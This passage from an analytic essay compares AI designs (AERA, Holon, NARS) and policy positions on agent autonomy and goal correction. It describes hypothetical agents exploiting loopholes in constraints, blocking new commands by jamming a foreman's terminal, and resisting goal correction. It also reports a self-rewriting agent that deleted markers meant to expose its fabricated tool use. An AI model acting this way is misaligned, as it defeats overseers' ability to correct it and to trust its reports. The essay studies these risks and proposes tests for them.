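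Everitt and colleagues doubt that locks of this kind would hold. They think it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself, so they consider it more robust to build one that has no incentive to do so. The chess program in their example found a way by using a bug in a text interface, a route its designers had presumably not foreseen. A lock was surely adequate for S1, the AERA agent that learned to conduct interviews, but it would be less reassuring in a system that could write software and operate other computers.

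A lock also preserves a drive only as the designers wrote it. S1's team defined pleasing the interviewer as getting a "thank you" or a new question. An agent with that goal might learn that interviewers also say "thank you" to cut off someone who is talking too much, and become tedious on purpose without having to rewrite anything. The designers would then want to change the goal, but AERA takes outside instructions only indirectly.

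### Work on command

Nivel later helped design a system that takes orders directly. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) equate general intelligence with the ability to perform "Work on Command". A system works on command if it can respond to new goals or constraints at any time and reuse what it learned from earlier tasks. In their example, a system is assembling a widget, X, when someone tells it to stop immediately and assemble Y instead, from a new specification, with most of its old tools and a few new ones, while avoiding certain defects and waste.

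Holon is supposed to handle changes of task by keeping its knowledge of causes separate from its tasks. If it has learned that a certain glue sets in one minute at 60 degrees, it can use that knowledge to make product Y as well as product X. It plans from its knowledge, current goals and constraints, and replans whenever any of these changes. Steunebrink and colleagues contrast this with deep learning, in which a system, once trained, needs retraining when its task changes. The contrast has weakened since 2022, because people now give language models new tasks by typing new instructions.

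Holon's design reverses the ideal that Nivel and Thórisson set out in 2009, of a machine that rebuilds its own motivations. Steunebrink and colleagues treat AI as a tool rather than an organism, and they use deadlines set by the user to keep the system's exploration relevant to its goals. In Castelfranchi's terms, Holon would have a great deal of executive autonomy and no goal autonomy. Steunebrink and colleagues have implemented the system, but their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how Holon behaves when a constraint obstructs it.

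### How a system might work around a constraint

Holon's safeguard is compositional reasoning, which means working out the properties of a whole from the properties of its parts. Suppose a factory robot must stay out of an area where people work. If every step of its plan keeps it outside, the whole plan does too. Energy use, however, adds up across steps, so two steps that use 6 units each will break a limit of 10, although neither would alone. A system that can work out how each property combines can reject a bad plan before carrying out any of it.

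A constraint that the robot must not enter an area would stop it from knowingly planning to do so, but not from sliding a heavy crate through the area. The robot also reasons from its model of the factory, so it could skid into the area on a patch of oil that the model didn't include. Better learning should make such accidents less common, but better planning could make the crate problem more common, since a better planner finds more of the routes that a rule leaves open. One self-rewriting agent was told to leave alone the markers meant to expose its made-up tool use, but it deleted them.

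The most serious workaround would be to prevent the next command. Suppose Holon has to finish 100 of widget X by noon, and it has learned that the foreman switches production to Y whenever a certain truck arrives. Holon now knows that the truck's arrival would make it fail. If it judged the future as a realistic agent does, it might delay the truck or jam the foreman's terminal. Steunebrink and colleagues require the system to respond to commands at any time, but they do not explain what would stop it from preventing one.

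The ignorant agent suggests a partial remedy. An agent that plans as though its present goals will last, whatever happens, sees no loss in a new command and won't do anything to avoid one. But it can't prepare for one either. At 11:59 it might use the last of the glue on X, although everyone in the factory knows that Y is next. It would also unplug the foreman's terminal if it needed the socket. A designer could add a constraint that the terminal must stay connected, but that constraint could also have gaps.

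### Positions against full autonomy

Some researchers would rather limit autonomy itself than rely on safeguards inside a fully autonomous system. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

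Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels by how much an AI model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between prepared paths. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue and with which step. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it. Below the top level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might open a connection they hadn't foreseen.

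They considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, drawing on research, news reports, surveys and companies' descriptions of their products. They expect more autonomy to make agents more helpful and efficient but also to increase risks to safety, privacy and security, and they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. These conclusions are reasoned judgments rather than measurements. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The example strongly supports human checks on grave decisions, but it is less relevant to agents that write code, because the faulty computers were not agents of that kind.

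Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy mainly by the means an agent can use. In their sample code for the top level, the agent creates a program from a user's request, so it counts as fully autonomous even though the user supplied the goal. An agent that chose its own goals but used only prepared tools would rank lower. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" also makes it hard to tell which agents are fully autonomous. For example, a coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer writes and runs new code, but within constraints. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and for ways to verify that agents cannot override human limits, and AERA and Holon would need both too.

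Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Semafor that a "humanist" superintelligence must not have total autonomy or be able to improve itself or set its own goals, according to *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes his plan for a team to build subordinate, controllable systems. His rules would exclude the Constructor. Holon would satisfy the rule about goals, but it would break the one about self-improvement if ordinary learning counts as self-improvement.

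In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to guide model development from 2027. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft asked for feedback on the principles, which ban certain actions. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the company ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Its models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

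The rule against workarounds addresses the crate problem only if a model can recognize a workaround. The factory robot would have to understand that whoever banned it from the area wanted to protect the people there. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is too early to know whether training can produce this understanding. If it can, the method will resemble Wang's education more than AERA's lock, because a language model learns such rules from examples and feedback, not from a separate module that learning cannot change.

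### Correcting a goal and resisting a bad order

The proposals look different depending on who wants to change the goal. Suppose a hospital tells a delivery robot to make as many deliveries as it can. A year later, the managers notice that it neglects the distant wards, because each trip there takes so long, and they want it to serve all the wards fairly. On another day, a thief tells the robot to bring a box of painkillers to the parking lot. Their designs suggest that the four kinds of system would respond roughly as follows:

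| Kind of system | The managers correct the goal | The thief gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic agent | Resists, because it would make fewer deliveries | Obeys only if this helps it make more deliveries |
| NARS | Accepts the new goal, but may go on avoiding distant wards | Accepts the order as one more goal, perhaps with little effect |
| AERA | Keeps its old drive unless the designers replace it | Judges the order by what it knows and by its drives |
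| Holon | Makes a new plan at once | Makes a new plan at once, unless a constraint or a check on the speaker prevents it |

The qualities that make a system easy to correct also make it easy to misuse. Holon is the easiest for the managers to correct, but it also resists the thief least. A designer could add a password, but the robot would then treat anyone who stole it as a manager. AERA is better protected against strangers, but its designers' mistakes are harder to fix.

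Education might also work for only part of a system's life. If a machine became a realistic agent as it grew more capable, it would start to resist lessons that changed its goals. Designers could avoid this by giving it a permanent goal of doing what people want and letting it learn what that is. Teaching would then change its beliefs about people but not its utility function, so it would have reason to welcome further teaching and to protect its goal. This is close to the approach Muehlhauser favored. But the designers would have to define "what people want" correctly at the start, and Wang's doubt about whether people agree on anything applies to this goal as much as to a longer list of goals.

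### Observations that would favor each answer

Omohundro's prediction would gain support if agents resisted changes to their goals, and resisted more as they became more capable. Experimenters could tell an agent in the middle of a long project that they were about to replace its goal, and leave it an easy way to stop them. They could tell another copy that they were about to reword its goal without changing the meaning. If the agent interfered only with the replacement, it would be protecting its goal rather than reacting to any edit. It would count against the prediction if very capable agents understood that their goals were about to be replaced and regularly let it happen.

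Testing Wang's view would take longer. Researchers could give many copies of one system the same initial goals and different experiences, then offer them the same choices months later. If the copies had developed different goals, and the initial goals no longer explained their choices, Wang would be right that designers can't settle goals in advance. For education to be a useful substitute for fixing goals, copies with similar education would also have to end up with similar goals, even in situations their education never covered. If they didn't, designers could neither fix goals nor teach them reliably.

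The best test for AERA and Holon would make obedience conflict with the system's goals. A system would work for months under a rule with a loophole that helped it reach those goals, and it would receive new commands when it had nearly finished a task. If more capable versions accepted the commands as readily as weaker ones and exploited the loophole no more often, that would be evidence in favor of limits. If more capable versions exploited the loophole more often, a system's good record would provide little reassurance about its successor.
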